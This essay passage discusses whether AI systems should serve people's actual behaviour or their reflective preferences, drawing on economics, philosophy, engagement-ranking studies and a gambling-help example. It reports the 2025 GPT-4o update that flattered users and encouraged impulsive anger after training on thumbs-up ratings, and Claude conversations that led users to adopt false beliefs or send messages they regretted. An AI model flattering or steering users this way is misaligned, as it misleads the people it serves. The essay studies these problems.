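Replacing every simulation with people would be too slow. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This is practical for refunds and flight changes. Testing with people in crisis, even on a small scale, raises the ethical problem that led developers to simulate them, so transcripts that people choose to share may be the best check available.

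## Should an AI follow what people do or what they would want on reflection?

An AI that expects too much reflection could sometimes help people because of its mistake. An assistant that correctly predicts pizza on Wednesday might have the order ready when the cook gets home. One that wrongly expects the cook to make dinner might suggest a ten-minute recipe for the vegetables, and the cook might be glad of it the next day. So perhaps the errors in how models predict people are harmless or even useful. The argument runs as follows:

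1. An AI should serve what people would want after informed and unhurried thought, even when they act differently.
2. Language models describe people as more reflective than they are.
3. Such a description is closer to what people would want after that kind of thought than an accurate description of their behaviour would be.
4. So the models' errors help an AI to serve people, or at least do little harm.

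The evidence only partly supports the claim that models make people too reflective. Simulated people know too much, and models that reason about stated odds calculate too well, but simulated people also like too many videos and vote too strictly by ideology. Even if models always made people too reflective, it would be unclear whether an AI should follow what people would want on reflection, and whether this kind of error would help it do so.

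### Wants that people would disown

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, a classic defence of serving considered wants, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) argues that a society should try to satisfy people's true preferences. These are the preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He distinguishes them from manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour and which may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion.

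On his view, only a person's own wants can be the final standard for what is good for them, so he did not mean that experts should decide this for everyone else. If we say that someone wants something that is bad for them, we must mean that the want conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

The argument is most convincing when the conflict comes from a factual mistake. In a later essay, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes a man with pneumonia who asks for a medicine that won't work because he wrongly believes it is the best one. Few people would say that a doctor helps him by prescribing it.

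People can know all the facts and still act against their own wishes. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants to be free of that desire. The second want is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about a desire. Frankfurt contrasts this addict with a "wanton", who may reason well about how to get the drug but doesn't care which desire wins. The two could behave identically, and an AI that supplied the drug to both would be treating the unwilling addict as if he didn't care either.

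### Refilling the bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that online platforms often mistake what people do for what they want. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

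Their mathematical model assumes a well-meaning platform that wants only to make its users happy. A user looks at one item after another, such as videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the user's forward-looking side decides whether to stay. This side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. W is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere. If the user visits the platform, the averages are

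items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user still wants, and the second covers those viewed only on impulse. If the benefit would be negative, the user's forward-looking side avoids the platform altogether.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average, and each is worth 0.5 more than doing something else.

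| Probability that an item appeals to impulse (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

If the platform measures only how many items people view, it will keep making its content harder to put down. Viewing peaks at 15 items, when p is five-sixths and the user gains nothing from the visit. If p rises further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the content people view for longest gives them no benefit.

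A platform could also raise viewing to 14 items by offering content that stays interesting for longer. With p at 0 and q at about 0.93, the user would gain 7 instead of 1. Both changes lead to the same number of items viewed, so that number can't show which kind of change the platform has made.

In the model, if content that is hard to put down is also more enjoyable, users benefit from more of it up to a point. But the model assumes that a person's real preferences are those of their forward-looking side. The formula therefore gives no value to the last four videos someone watched, even if they thoroughly enjoyed them and regret only the late bedtime.

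### Approval in the moment

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter showed people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what users would reply to, share or linger over. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

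Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users valued the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological list. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was a poor measure of users' preferences mainly when the tweets were political.

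Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's tweets by what the user had said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility overall, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, in which case reflection may not make people less partisan. However, each ranking drew on only about 20 tweets, and users gave a quick answer about each one rather than thinking it over at length.

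AI developers have also relied too much on users' quick approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days.

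OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its later account was more cautious, suggesting that several changes may have combined to cause it. The episode shows that approval in a short trial can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show what users would have thought on reflection, because it was OpenAI that decided to withdraw the update.

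Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to comparing approval with regret. They used a model to search conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, at about 1 in 1,300 for false beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic.

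The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received more approval than average. But approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had actually acted against their values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

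This is useful evidence, but the method exaggerates the contrast. The model identified such actions partly from signs of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it lower. Sharma and colleagues also compared different conversations, so they didn't track whether the same people first approved and later felt regret.

The researchers separately tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and the researchers looked at which answers the reward model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers hardly changed how often the answers encouraged users to give up their own judgement. The reward model neither strongly favoured such answers, as users' ratings might have suggested it would, nor discouraged them.

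### Is there a rational self to consult?

This evidence suggests that an AI shouldn't simply give people whatever they approve of at the time, but it doesn't show that everyone has a definite set of reflective preferences for an AI to serve instead. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who try to work out what people would choose without their psychological biases. They argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent or why it should have the preferences economists look for.

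In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But it isn't clear whether the first price is too high or the second too low, and thinking harder may not reveal a correct price.

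In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. Their hunger when choosing was a bad reason to prefer a different snack a week later, but that doesn't make either an apple or a chocolate bar the right choice.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, an AI can safely assume that the customer would rather pay less. It can't correct a student's price for a mug in the same way. A language model would still name a price if asked what the student would pay on reflection, but there might be no right answer.

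*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that we can correct people's preferences without imagining an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This answers the psychological objection, but consistency alone doesn't determine which value is right, because a student who valued the mug at $3.12 in both situations would be as consistent as one who valued it at $7.12.

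### Loyalty, habit and other people's ideals

People who do have reflective preferences may prefer not to deliberate. Someone might want to visit a sick friend without weighing up the benefits, or to keep a family tradition without asking every year whether it is the best use of a weekend. In Frankfurt's terms, they want loyalty or habit to move them. The cook may have decided years ago to have pizza on evenings when they are tired. A model's prediction based on careful deliberation about dinner would then be wrong about both what the cook does and what the cook wants on reflection.

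Loyalties that people have thought through can also be harmful. Harsanyi says that moral decisions should ignore malice, envy and sadism, even if these survive careful thought. An AI that adopted this rule might refuse to spread hatred of the other party even to users who still wanted it after careful thought. It would then be refusing because of the harm to other people, not because of what the user would want on reflection.

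A model may also mistake what an educated person would say for what someone would want on reflection. An assistant might tell someone who enjoys game shows that they would really rather watch documentaries. Models have already made similar mistakes, such as exaggerating the taste for classical music and jazz among simulated people with high incomes. Harsanyi warned that people, too, can convince themselves that they have preferences they consider sophisticated, and he refused to count these as real.

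Reflective preferences can also be unusual. Harsanyi expected most dying patients to want strong painkillers, but he mentions that Sigmund Freud refused them in his painful last illness because he wanted to think clearly. A model that predicted Freud's choice from what most well-informed patients would choose would have been wrong.

Such mistakes are especially worrying when an AI acts on them without asking. Infante and colleagues point out that a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is openly overriding a real desire. But if we call an adult's choice a mistake, overriding it can look like helping the adult get what they want. It is also hard to argue with an AI when it acts on a prediction of what you would think if you were wiser.

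An AI can also be paternalistic by refusing to decide. Many of the people in Anthropic's study asked Claude what to do, and Sharma and colleagues accept that this could reflect a lasting wish to defer to it. An assistant that answers every such request with questions about the user's values may be imposing its developers' ideal of a reflective person.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI. It proposes that an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. Doctors similarly have duties beyond satisfying their patients' preferences. Under this proposal, an AI wouldn't need to discover a person's hidden rational self, but it would still have to predict behaviour. For example, a doctor who prescribes pills three times a day should know whether the patient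 will remember to take them.

### Helping someone to stop gambling

Suppose a man has thought about his online betting and asks an AI assistant to help him stop. Harsanyi treats an addict's decision to seek help as good evidence of a real preference, provided the addict has considered the facts, and he would say the same of a decision not to seek help. The assistant still shouldn't assume that all gambling is a mistake. Harsanyi describes someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, although the ticket returns only $1 on average. The buyer may badly need $1,000 for a deposit on a car and hardly miss the $5.

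The assistant now has the right goal and has to choose a method. It could send the man a reminder of his reasons on Friday evening or, with his permission, block betting sites for the weekend. In this example, he rates the harm of a weekend of gambling at 100 points and the inconvenience of the block at 5, because it also cuts off some sports news. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the forecast affects the choice.

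| Forecast | Gambles after reminder | Gambles despite block | Expected cost of reminder | Expected cost of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 10% | 60 | 15 |
| Too reflective | 5% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

An assistant with the accurate forecast chooses the block. An assistant that expects people to do what they have decided to do sends only the reminder, because it estimates that the block would lose slightly more points than it saves. The man's actual expected loss is then 60 points instead of 15, so the assistant serves his reflective preference badly by assuming he will act on it.

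So an AI needs to keep its forecast separate from its goal. If it treated the 60% chance of gambling as evidence of what the man wants, it might open the betting site for him. A gambling company could use the same forecast to offer him a free bet on Friday evening. An AI that predicts impulses accurately is more useful to people who want help resisting them, but also more dangerous when used to exploit them.

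On Saturday at midnight, the man might tell the assistant to remove the block. The assistant can't be sure whether he has changed his mind or just feels an urge to bet. They could agree in advance that the block will end 24 hours after he asks, so he can bet on Sunday night if he still wants to. This is less paternalistic than letting the assistant decide, because the man chose the rule himself. But it still requires predicting how long his urges will last, since a 24-hour delay won't help much if they usually last three days.

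### How to test a claim about someone's reflective view

Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can directly observe what a person would want with full information. Deliberative polls come closer to observing this, because people answer again after discussing the issues. To test a model's predictions about individuals, researchers would have to compare each prediction with that person's considered answer.

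An overall score could be misleading. Suppose 50 out of 100 people answer yes to a question, and yes is also the answer most graduates give. After a week of reading and discussion, 20 people have changed from no to yes and 10 from yes to no. The table shows how well two simple methods would predict the considered answers.

| Prediction | Correct out of 100 | Correct among the 20 who changed to yes | Correct among the 10 who changed to no |
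|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their first answer | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone says yes | 60 | 20 | 0 |

Both methods are right most of the time without capturing how people reflect. A model that only predicted what educated people tend to say would do as well as the second method. There would be better evidence that a model captures reflection if it also predicted which people would move away from the educated people's answer.

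The test would need a comparison group that waited a week without the information. People in Park and colleagues' interview study changed many of their survey answers within two weeks, so some changes may have little to do with reflection. Participants also shouldn't see the model's prediction first, because it might persuade them. If their considered answers still depended on how the question was worded, as the price people put on the mug depended on whether they owned it, participants might not have a settled view for the model to predict.

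Researchers could also ask someone like the gambler months later whether he was glad of the help. But later approval isn't always informed. In the Claude conversations, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations more favourably than average. The gambler's approval would be better evidence if he knew how much he had bet and lost since asking for help.
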